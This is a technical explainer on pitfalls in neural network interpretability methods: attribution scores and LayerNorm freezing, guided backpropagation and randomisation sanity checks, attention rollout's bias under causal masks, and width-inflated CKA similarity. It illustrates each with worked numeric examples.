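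Suppose that in a stream with four entries, the embedding writes (2, 2, 2, 0), an attention head writes (2, 0, −2, 0) and an MLP layer writes (0, 2, 0, 0). Their sum is x = (4, 4, 0, 0), which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so LayerNorm turns it into (1, 1, −1, −1). If the output weights are (3, 0, 1, 0), the logit is 3 − 1 = 2. The gradient of the logit at x is (0.75, −0.75, 0.25, −0.25). Its dot product with each component's output gives scores of 0.5 for the embedding, 1 for the attention head and −1.5 for the MLP layer, which sum to 0.

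Some apparent findings follow from this cancellation alone. If a researcher divides the vectors into those from early layers and those from late layers, the two groups' totals are equal and opposite for every prompt, so their correlation over a thousand prompts is −1. An untrained network gives the same correlation, so it is not evidence that the late layers correct the early ones. Similarly, if any vector has a positive score, at least one other must have a negative score, so researchers should expect to find a component that opposes the model's answer. Which component opposes it, and by how much, does depend on the weights and the prompt.

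The cancellation applies to direct scores at the final stream. It doesn't generally hold at the input, because doubling the embeddings does not double what later layers add to them. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) identifies these additions and the constants as the reasons LayerNorm's scale invariance does not extend to the whole transformer. The total at the input can still be badly wrong. In a transformer that Ali and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits, it was almost anticorrelated with the output. Attention contributes to such errors too, because its weights also depend on the input.

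### Treating the scale as a constant

To fix this, Ali and colleagues treat the factor 1/√(ε + Var) as a fixed number when computing the gradient, although it depends on x. LayerNorm then behaves like a linear function, which has degree 1, so the scores add up to the logit apart from any added constants. The network's outputs don't change. They also treat the attention weights as fixed when computing the gradient.

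In the four-entry example, freezing the scale changes the gradient to (1, −0.5, 0, −0.5). The table compares the resulting scores with the ordinary scores and with the drop in the logit from removing each vector and recomputing LayerNorm.

| Vector | Ordinary gradient | Frozen scale | Fall in logit on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Attention head | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
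| MLP layer | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Total | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Freezing gives exactly the right answer for the attention head, but the ordinary gradient is closer for the MLP layer. The two scores are related by a formula. Write x̃ for the stream after subtracting its mean. With ε and added constants ignored,

ordinary score of u = frozen score of u − logit × (u · x̃) / (x̃ · x̃)

The last fraction is u's share of the stream's squared length, and the shares of all the vectors add up to 1. The attention head's share is 8/16, so its ordinary score is 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The subtracted term appears because a vector pointing along the stream also raises the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by.

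In 2022, Ali and colleagues tested the repair on small transformers. In one experiment, they started with a blank film review, restored its words in order of score, and recorded how quickly the classifier's probability for the correct class rose. Gradient times input scored 0.847 on this test, where higher is better. Freezing the attention weights raised the score to 0.855, freezing the LayerNorm scale raised it to 0.907, and freezing both raised it to 0.908.

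Mehri and colleagues found the same ordering in a larger vision transformer. They hid parts of each image, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how much accuracy fell. The full set of repairs scored 74.1. Without the attention repair the score was 68.0, and without the LayerNorm repair it was 55.3, not far above the 50.9 for no repairs.

Research on the internal components of language models now uses the same idea. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt and measures the effect, which is slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates that effect by multiplying the gradient by the change in activation. Euler's theorem doesn't fix the total here, because the multiplier is the difference between two activations rather than the activation itself. But the estimate can be inaccurate when the change is large.

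In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced that gradient with LRP coefficients and compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. The prompts tested whether a model could tell who receives an object in a sentence. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. This improvement cannot be attributed to the handling of LayerNorm alone, because the method also freezes the attention weights and part of each activation function.

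Researchers still use these rules. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats the normalisation scale and the attention pattern as constants in its version of RelP. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies LRP rules, including those from Ali and colleagues, to transformers trained on single-cell data.

### What the repair costs

The repair changes the total from zero to the logit, but the total is still fixed by design and would equal the network's logit even if the weights were random. Finding that the repaired scores add up correctly therefore confirms only that the repair is in place.

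Freezing the scale also hides any effect that works through the scale, so a component that makes the model less confident by enlarging the stream could go unnoticed. In the four-entry example, suppose another layer writes (1, 2, 0, 0) into the stream. Its frozen score is 0 because it doesn't change the weighted sum that the logit is based on. But it raises the standard deviation from 2 to about 2.77, which lowers the logit from 2 to about 1.44. The ordinary gradient gives this vector a score of −0.75, which has the right sign.

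Another drawback is that the scores may depend on how a programmer wrote the function. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores. Gradients meet this requirement, since they depend only on the function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP does not. AttnLRP is a version of LRP that passes relevance through the attention weights instead of holding them fixed, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains. When the network multiplies two quantities, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between them.

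For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ equals 24 at (2, 3, 4). The factors' scores are 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, and 12, 6 and 6 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃). Gradient times input gives each factor 24 in both cases. The total is 72, three times the output, which follows from Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions of degree 3.

To test this on real data, You et al. built two simplified attention networks that classify handwritten digits, with the same weights but a different order of matrix multiplications. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, while their integrated gradients scores had a correlation of 1. But integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing each pixel, so a method can be invariant and still do poorly. Standard attention has a nonlinear step between its multiplications, which prevents this reordering, so the experiment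 doesn't show how large the problem is in ordinary transformers.

The proof covers the rule for splitting products, not the frozen LayerNorm scale, but the same objection applies to freezing. LayerNorm computes x̃/s, where s is the standard deviation, and this is the same function as (x̃ × s)/s². Freezing the denominator makes the scores add up to the logit in the first version and to twice the logit in the second. Programmers have little reason to write LayerNorm the second way, so this matters less in practice, but scores computed with a frozen denominator still depend on how the network is written.

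You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP with the rules of Ali and colleagues, which hold the attention weights fixed, on a language model that classifies film reviews. They masked one word at a time and measured the change in the logit. On short reviews, these changes had a correlation of 0.52 with the fixed-attention scores and 0.22 with the AttnLRP scores. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Holding the attention weights fixed ignores one way that words affect the output, but the resulting scores matched the effect of masking words at least as well as the AttnLRP scores, which take it into account.

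## Heat maps that barely depend on what the network learned

Backpropagation computes a gradient one layer at a time, starting at the output and working backward. Freezing LayerNorm's scale changes this procedure only at the LayerNorm layers. Several older methods for image classifiers change it throughout the network because this produces much cleaner-looking heat maps. Many of these maps hardly depend on the network's later layers, so the map for "cat" can be almost identical to the map for "dog". Attention rollout, a score for transformers, loses information in a similar way.

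### Guided backpropagation and deconvolution

The ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass. Deconvolution ignores that input and blocks negative gradient values instead. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions. The example below applies all three rules to four units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
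| Input to the ReLU | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Gradient arriving from above | 0.5 | −1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Ordinary gradient passes on | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolution passes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a photograph of a cat, the ordinary gradient looks like noise, while guided backpropagation produces a crisp image of the cat. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the image is crisp because the method partly copies the input. Their proof starts with a small convolutional network with random weights. It compares many small filters, each a grid of weights, with every patch of the input, then applies a ReLU and a linear output layer.

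For a single patch, the map is the sum of the filters that respond to it, each multiplied by the weight that connects it to the class. Suppose the patch has two pixels, (1, 0), and the filters' weights come from a standard normal distribution. A filter responds if its dot product with the patch is positive, which here means its first weight is positive. Among the filters that respond, the first weight averages about 0.8 and the second averages 0, so the average filter is a slightly dimmer copy of the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters with positive output weights, so the copies add up. The ordinary gradient also includes filters with negative output weights, which cancel the copies and leave noise.

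The argument doesn't depend on training or on the class, but it does require small filters, because larger patches need more filters before the random parts average out. When Nie and colleagues connected every hidden unit to the whole image, 70,000 hidden units gave a less recognisable picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. Deconvolution produces noise in the small convolutional network. With max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, deconvolution copies the image too, because the largest values nearly always come from filters that responded.

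The proof covers only random weights. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues argue less formally that the copy is partial. Trained filters in the early layers respond to edges and similar patterns, so the map leaves out flat patches. In VGG-16, they compared two units in the first fully connected layer and found that their incoming weights had almost the same distribution. They infer that all such units yield nearly the same map, so it matters little how the later layers combine them.

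Two of their experiments support this. They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The ordinary gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps hardly changed. They also kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers and gave its fully connected layers random weights. The guided backpropagation map was almost the same as for the fully trained network, but randomising the first convolutional layer blurred it. Guided backpropagation therefore reflects training, but mainly that of the early layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) reaches similar conclusions under milder assumptions, which allow random weights that are not normally distributed.

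### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues turned comparisons like these into a general test. They computed a map for a trained network, then randomised its weights one layer at a time from the top down, recomputing the map after each step, until no trained weights were left. This took 17 stages for the Inception v3 classifier. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until each had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

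Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using rank correlation and SSIM, a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The ordinary gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, so they passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. For a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

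In their own experiments for *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that guided backpropagation ignores only the later layers, which agrees with Nie and colleagues. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that its maps stayed the same even when every layer was random, but Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the original code kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Ignoring the later layers is still a serious fault in an explanation of a classification, because the last layer computes the logits.

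Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Their maps of a bird still showed its outline after many layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed well above zero. The correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. This happens because both methods multiply gradients by the input. For example, multiplying an input of (0, 0, 2, 9) element by element with two unrelated gradients, (3, −1, 2, 1) and (−2, 4, 1, −1), gives (0, 0, 4, 9) and (0, 0, 2, −9). The absolute scores are in the same order, although the last pixel counts for the class in one case and against it in the other. Handwritten digits have a background of zeros, so these methods always show the digit, whatever the network has learned.

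Even in an untrained network, the ordinary gradient can show the outlines in an image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3×3 filter, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up. Each pixel contributes to nine filter outputs, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights linking it to the outputs where the ReLU is active. In a flat region, the pattern of active outputs is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same too. The pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge appear in the map.

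### Why products of non-negative matrices lose the class

Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop and one common version of LRP use the z⁺ rule, which works like basic LRP but counts only positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit, they receive 3/4, 1/4 and 0 of its relevance. Basic LRP would give them 3/2, 1/2 and −1.

For a given input, applying the rule at one layer amounts to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, in which all columns point in the same direction. Suppose that each layer has two units and that its matrix is

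A = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

with the semicolon separating the rows. The columns show where relevance goes if it all starts at one unit. Let the first output unit stand for "cat" and the second for "dog". The columns of A, A² and A⁴ are then the maps for the two classes after one, two and four layers.

| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
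| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two maps by 0.3, so after four layers nobody could tell which class a heat map was meant to explain.

The later layers lose their influence for the same reason. Suppose the top layer's matrix is instead [0.1 0.9; 0.9 0.1], which sends most of each unit's relevance to the other one. The map for "cat" moves only from (0.575, 0.425) to (0.559, 0.441). The same replacement at the bottom layer changes the map to (0.434, 0.566), which reverses the order of the two inputs. So the common direction still depends on the early layers and on the image.

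Negative entries can prevent the columns from aligning. If the 0.4 in A becomes −0.4, the two columns are still roughly at right angles after four multiplications. The theorem also requires that no two columns of the limiting matrix be perpendicular. The identity matrix breaks this condition, and multiplying it by itself leaves it unchanged, so its columns never align. In convolutional networks, filters that cover only one position mix channels but not positions, so the columns align separately at each location. Filters that cover several positions make the columns converge across the whole image, but more slowly.

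To measure how far relevance converges in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors and propagated both back to the early layers. For most of the modified rules they tested on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the cosine similarity between the two results was at least 0.99. In a network of only six layers, the median similarity for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999. They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

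PatternNet is one of the methods that converge. *Learning how to explain neural networks* proposed it to fix the confusion between signal and distractor. PatternNet replaces each unit's weights with an estimate of the signal direction. These estimates all lean towards the direction in which the activations vary most, so multiplying them together has much the same effect as the z⁺ rule. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason: its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear.

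DeepLIFT was the only modified method that still depended on the later layers. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other at every linear layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT responded to random weights, as did all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified.

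Other repairs have only partly worked. One uses basic LRP in the fully connected layers and a converging rule in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, the later layers can then brighten or dim whole regions of the map, but they can't pick out different details within a region. Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the result depend more on the class, but only by magnifying the small difference that remains between the two maps.

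Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because standard test images contain one kind of object, so a map that does not depend on the class still highlights the right object. They also acknowledge that such a map can be good enough for some purposes. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for example, local signs may predict the diagnosis well, and the image contains little conflicting evidence that the map could highlight by mistake.

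### Objections to the randomisation test

In 2023, Binder, Weber and colleagues argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that researchers should not use the randomisation test to rank methods. They began with a conflict between its results and those of another test, in which the researcher blurs the highest-scoring parts of an image first and records how quickly the class probability falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on the blurring test than the ordinary gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The order was roughly reversed on the randomisation test.

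Part of their explanation is that noise gets an excellent score. SSIM contains the factor

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2 + C)

where C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero. If both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.0009, the factor is 0.0009 / 0.0809, or about 0.01. A method that ignored the network and drew random numbers would therefore pass easily. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are themselves noisy, so their good scores may owe something to the noise as well as to their dependence on the weights.

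The other part concerns the lower layers, which keep their trained weights for most of the test. If these layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, nothing above them can, and an accurate map gives the grass a score of zero before and after randomisation. Channels with large activations also tend to stay important. For example, two equally large groups of channels might connect to a unit with random weights, one group with activations ten times as large as the other's. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group only a 3% chance of matching it.

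Randomising a layer changes the output of some architectures even less. ResNets have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer in the last part of a ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. A good explanation of that network should hardly change either, but this would lower its score on the test.

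These are good reasons to expect some resemblance between the maps before and after randomisation. They do not explain why Sixt and colleagues found near-identical maps for different classes, because every weight keeps its trained value in that comparison. The blurring test is also weak when a photograph contains only one object, because a map that outlines the object will do well even if the outline would be the same for any class. Binder and colleagues themselves accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check on whether the weights affect a map.

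The result of the test can also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps changed visibly when the network was random, so both methods passed. This is compatible with the earlier failures because guided backpropagation does depend on a network's early filters, which probably differ between networks trained to recognise different objects.

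A catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations from the German research centre DFKI describes a revised test by Hedström and colleagues (2024), which averages the results over noisy copies of each input. Averaging should remove some of noisy maps' advantage, but it doesn't correct for the trained lower layers or the skip connections. Binder and colleagues suggest randomising from the bottom up, or excluding the part of a map that passes through skip connections. They concede that such corrections have to be designed for each architecture, whereas the original test works on any.

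DFKI's catalogue also includes a test for the opposite fault, where a map is sensitive to something that has no effect on the network's output. The researcher adds a constant to all inputs and adjusts the first layer's biases to compensate, so the output stays exactly the same. If the map changes, it has this fault.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents passing the randomisation test as a necessary condition for any explanation method. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of its new vision transformer changed a great deal when the weights were randomised, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But maps of pure noise would also have changed a great deal. Supporting the stronger claim would require altering the highlighted regions and checking that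 the output changes. A null baseline, such as the usual difference between the maps of two random networks, would also help.

### Attention rollout

Multiplying non-negative matrices also causes problems in transformers. In each layer, an attention head assigns every token a set of non-negative weights, summing to 1, over the tokens it draws information from. People often display these weights as an explanation, but they are hard to interpret above the first few layers. By then each position already contains a mixture of information from many tokens, so a large weight on position 5 is not the same as a large weight on the fifth word.

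Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They average the heads in each layer to get a matrix A, whose rows hold the weights for each token. The residual stream also carries each token's own vector forward, so they replace A with

½A + ½I

where I is the identity matrix, which assigns each token entirely to itself. The rollout is the product of these matrices over all layers.

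The researchers tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time in each sentence and measured the effect on the prediction. At the last layer, these effects had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with the rollout scores and 0.29 with the raw attention weights. Rollout's advantage was slight on a pretrained model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

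### Two tokens and a causal mask

In those experiments every token could attend to the whole sentence. Most language models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. With two tokens and uniform attention, the first token can attend only to itself and the second divides its attention equally:

A = [1 0; ½ ½]

½A + ½I = [1 0; ¼ ¾]

At each layer, the second token keeps 0.75 of its remaining weight on itself, and the rest moves to the first token, where it stays. After L layers, the second token has 0.75ᴸ left. For 12 layers this is 0.032, so about 97% of the second token's attribution lies on the first token, whatever the two words are.

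*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) explains that attention in an untrained transformer is close to uniform, and derives an exact formula for prompts of any length. In longer prompts, each layer of uniform attention multiplies the attribution's average distance from the first token by the same factor of 0.75. For the last token of a 1,000-token prompt, 12 layers move the average position from 1,000 to about 33.

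As layers are added, the rows of the product converge, so the rollout ends up giving every token the same explanation. With a causal mask, the shared row has all its weight on the first token. In a two-token example with uniform attention and no mask, each token gets half the weight. In a trained transformer without a mask, the shared row depends on the attention weights and may still be informative about the text.

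The collapse also happens when attention is not uniform. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in transformers without residual connections, the weight in the product of the attention matrices converges exponentially to the first token, whatever the text. The proof assumes that the network's weights stay bounded as it gets deeper. The softmax function, which produces the attention weights, then gives every visible token at least some minimum share, and with each layer the weight moves further towards the beginning. If each token can see only a window of recent tokens, the convergence is slower but has the same end point. If all tokens can see the first K tokens, the weight ends up spread over those K.

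### How trained language models compare

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, added residual connections to this analysis. They write each layer's matrix as

(1 − λ)I + λA

where λ is the share that comes from attention. Under similar assumptions, the product collapses onto the first token if the λ's of successive layers add up to infinity, and does not collapse if their sum is finite. Standard rollout sets λ to ½ in every layer, so it must collapse in the limit.

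Actual models have a limited number of layers, and their λ need not be anywhere near ½. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate it from the size of the residual stream before and after an attention layer and the size of the layer's own output:

λ = (size after + size of attention output − size before) / (2 × size after)

If the stream has size 10 and the attention layer adds a vector of size 1 at right angles to it, the stream's new size is 10.05 and λ is about 0.05. In the two-token example, the second token would then keep nearly three quarters of its own attribution after 12 layers instead of 3%.

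They compared three versions of rollout with the measured influence of each token in ten trained language models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They mainly measured influence by the size of the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input token, averaged over many prompts. They measured the mismatch as the average distance that a rollout's attribution would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the prompt's length. The table gives the average over 30 combinations of model and dataset, and the results for two of the models on a single dataset.

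| Version of rollout | Average | Falcon-RW-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only (λ = 1) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Standard rollout (λ = ½) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Measured λ | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Standard rollout was hardly better than leaving out the residual connections. In the trained models, early and recent tokens usually had more influence than those in the middle, and standard rollout missed the influence of the recent ones. So the collapse predicted by the two-token example does occur in the score, but it is a poor description of the networks.

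Using the measured λ accounts for the influence of position, but it doesn't necessarily reveal much about the text. Five of the ten models use ALiBi, a scheme that reduces attention to distant tokens by fixed amounts. For these models, Herasimchyk and colleagues discarded all the attention that depended on content and kept only the causal mask, the fixed reductions and the measured λ. The mismatch was still only 0.02 to 0.15. The average influence of each position can therefore be predicted without knowing which words attend to which. Matching this average doesn't show that a rollout identifies the words that mattered in a particular prompt.

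In *AtMan* (2023), the researchers found a different artefact in trained attention. When they adapted rollout to a causal model that takes both images and text, the attribution was concentrated on the last two patches of the image, and they suspected that the causal mask was responsible. On a test of locating objects in photographs, rollout had a mean average precision of 43.6, compared with 65.5 for their own method, which suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect.

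Abnar and Zuidema had warned in their original paper that causal masks would bias rollout towards the initial tokens. They advised researchers to correct for the number of tokens each position can see before using rollout on models with these masks. Running rollout with uniform attention, as in the two-token example, shows how large the bias is for a given number of layers and prompt length.

Vision transformers have no causal mask, so their rollouts don't collapse onto the first patch. But an image's rollout is still the same for every class, because the calculation never uses the output layer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges this and uses rollout anyway, as a direct record of how attention routes information from the patches to the token that the classifier reads. Randomising the output layer would leave such a map unchanged,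 so the map can't explain why the network scored one class above another. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) similarly limits its claims, specifying that terms such as "information flow" refer only to what the rollout matrix encodes, and not to how the transformer's hidden states develop.

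## Similarity between networks that grows with their width

Researchers also compare two networks' activations on the same inputs to see whether the networks represent those inputs similarly. One popular similarity score averages about 0.8 out of 1 for two sets of activations that are pure noise, if there are 1,024 inputs and each layer has 4,096 units.

### Three ways to compare activations

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) lists questions that comparing networks' representations could answer: whether two networks learn similar representations from different random starting weights, which layers correspond in networks of different designs, and how much the training data matters.

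A layer's activations on n inputs form a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and each column is shifted so that its mean is zero. The other network's activations form a matrix Y. Subtracting one matrix from the other would not give a useful comparison, because the order of the units is arbitrary and the layers may have different widths. A similarity score therefore has to ignore some differences, and the common scores vary in which ones they ignore.

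Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is usually the mean of these correlations or of their squares.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by comparing the inputs within each network. The dot products between all pairs of rows make an n × n table for each network, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. An equivalent formula is

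CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which inputs are nearest to each other in each network. For each input, the researcher lists the k inputs with the closest activations in each network. The score is the fraction of the k inputs that appear on both lists, averaged over all inputs. For example, with k = 3, if a beach photograph's nearest neighbours are photographs of sea, harbour and desert in one network and sea, desert and field in the other, its overlap is 2/3.

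### When every wide layer gets the same score

CCA gives the same result if we replace X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with this property has the same value for every full-rank representation whose width is at least the number of inputs. The property seems reasonable because the next layer could cancel A by multiplying its weights by the inverse of A.

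Suppose that X and Y both have n rows, n columns and rank n. Then X has an inverse, and the matrix A = X⁻¹Y is invertible and satisfies XA = Y. Since the score is the same for X and XA, it is the same for X and Y. With two inputs and two units, for example,

X = [1 1; 0 1], Y = [2 0; 1 3], A = [1 −3; 1 3]

and multiplying X by A gives Y. If there are more units than inputs, we can add rows to X, at right angles to the existing ones, until it is square and invertible, and do the same for Y. The same construction gives a matrix A that turns the enlarged X into the enlarged Y, and the original n rows of that equation are XA = Y. Centring the columns lowers the highest possible rank to n − 1, but all centred matrices of that rank have the same column space, so a similar argument works.

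With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 units, CCA therefore gives a trained network the same similarity score with a table of random numbers as with itself. The problem is milder for narrower layers. For two independent random layers of width d, the squared canonical correlations average d/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and d is smaller than n. With 1,024 inputs, that average is 0.25 for 256 units and 0.5 for 512.

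Adding inputs helps, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has examples. They also object that CCA weights every direction in activation space equally, even though networks trained from different starting weights tend to share the directions in which their activations vary most. CKA is unaffected only by rotations and changes of overall scale, so it gives those directions more weight. It correctly matched the layers of such networks, where earlier scores failed.

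### The similarity of pure noise

The theorem doesn't apply to CKA, but width still affects its value. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, start with two unrelated layers of widths d₁ and d₂, whose units produce independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The cross-covariance matrix contains the sample covariance of every pair of units, one from each layer. The true covariance is always zero, but with n inputs the expected square of each sample covariance is 1/(n − 1). The matrix has d₁d₂ entries, so the expected sum of their squares is

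d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

For two layers of 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs, this is about 16,400.

CKA divides this sum by the equivalent quantity for each layer compared with itself. Let both layers have width d. A layer's own covariance matrix has d diagonal entries close to 1, and about d² other entries whose squares average roughly 1/n. Its squares therefore add up to about d + d²/n, and

CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

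This equals 0.2 for 256 units and 0.8 for 4,096. Larger models usually have wider layers, so a plot of CKA against model size could rise steadily even if the models had nothing in common. Kornblith and colleagues reported that wider networks learn more similar representations. Results of this kind need a separate baseline for each width.

The nearest-neighbour score has a much lower baseline. If the networks are unrelated, each of the k neighbours on one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the expected score is about 0.01, whatever the width.

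Width also inflates CKA when two networks do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA tends to 1 as the layers get wider, even if the true value is much lower. In their model, a true CKA of c becomes approximately

(d + nc) / (n + d)

so with 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs, a true value of 0.25 becomes 0.85. The difference between no similarity and a CKA of 0.25 has shrunk to 0.05.

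Activations in trained networks are not white noise, and usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all random pairings of the inputs:

√(D₁D₂) / (n − 1)

D is a layer's effective dimension, the square of the sum of the variances along its principal directions, divided by the sum of their squares. Three directions with equal variances have an effective dimension of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5. Two layers of 4,096 units, each with an effective dimension of 50, would have a baseline of 0.05. The figure of 0.8 therefore applies to activations that spread evenly in all directions, and the baseline for a real network has to be measured.

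### Debiased CKA

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two tables of dot products. Random vectors in a wide layer are nearly at right angles, so with 4,096 units an input's dot product with itself is about 4,096, while its dot products with other inputs are typically around 64 in size. These large diagonals make the tables similar but contain no information about how the inputs relate to one another.

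Debiased CKA sets the diagonal to zero and corrects for the smaller bias that centring leaves. Shi and colleagues show that its average over random pairings is exactly zero. It takes little computation and is a good choice for comparing two layers selected in advance. But the correction is specific to CKA and doesn't account for a search over many layers.

### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

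Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. If the scores were independent and normally distributed around the baseline, the highest of 144 would average about 2.6 standard deviations above it, and the highest of 2,304 about 3.5.

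Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than this. Gröger and colleagues still found the effect in simulations with noise, where the highest CKA was larger for 128-layer networks than for 2-layer networks.

With many inputs, however, chance adds very little to the score. By the formulas in Shi and colleagues, debiased CKA has a standard deviation of 0.0014 over random pairings of 1,024 inputs, so 3.5 standard deviations are only 0.005. A larger concern for ordinary CKA is that baselines differ between layers, so the highest score may come from the layers with the highest effective dimension, even if other layers have more in common.

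### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both width and layer search by shuffling the inputs. In a comparison of images with captions, they leave the rows of X in place and shuffle the rows of Y, so that each image is paired with a random caption. They then recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times. The threshold τ is roughly the 95th percentile of the 200 shuffled scores and the real one, and

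calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative values set to zero. In the example above, a score of 0.85 and a threshold of about 0.80 give 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which is the true value.

A researcher who reports the highest score over all layer pairs must search the shuffled scores in the same way. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to every layer at once, record the highest score for that shuffle, and compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. In their simulations, scores were still somewhat inflated when they calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the highest result.

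The method works for any similarity score with a known maximum, even if nobody has derived a baseline for it. It assumes that all pairings are equally likely if the networks are unrelated. Inputs that come in groups, such as several photographs of the same dog, break this assumption, so the researcher has to use shuffles that preserve the groups.

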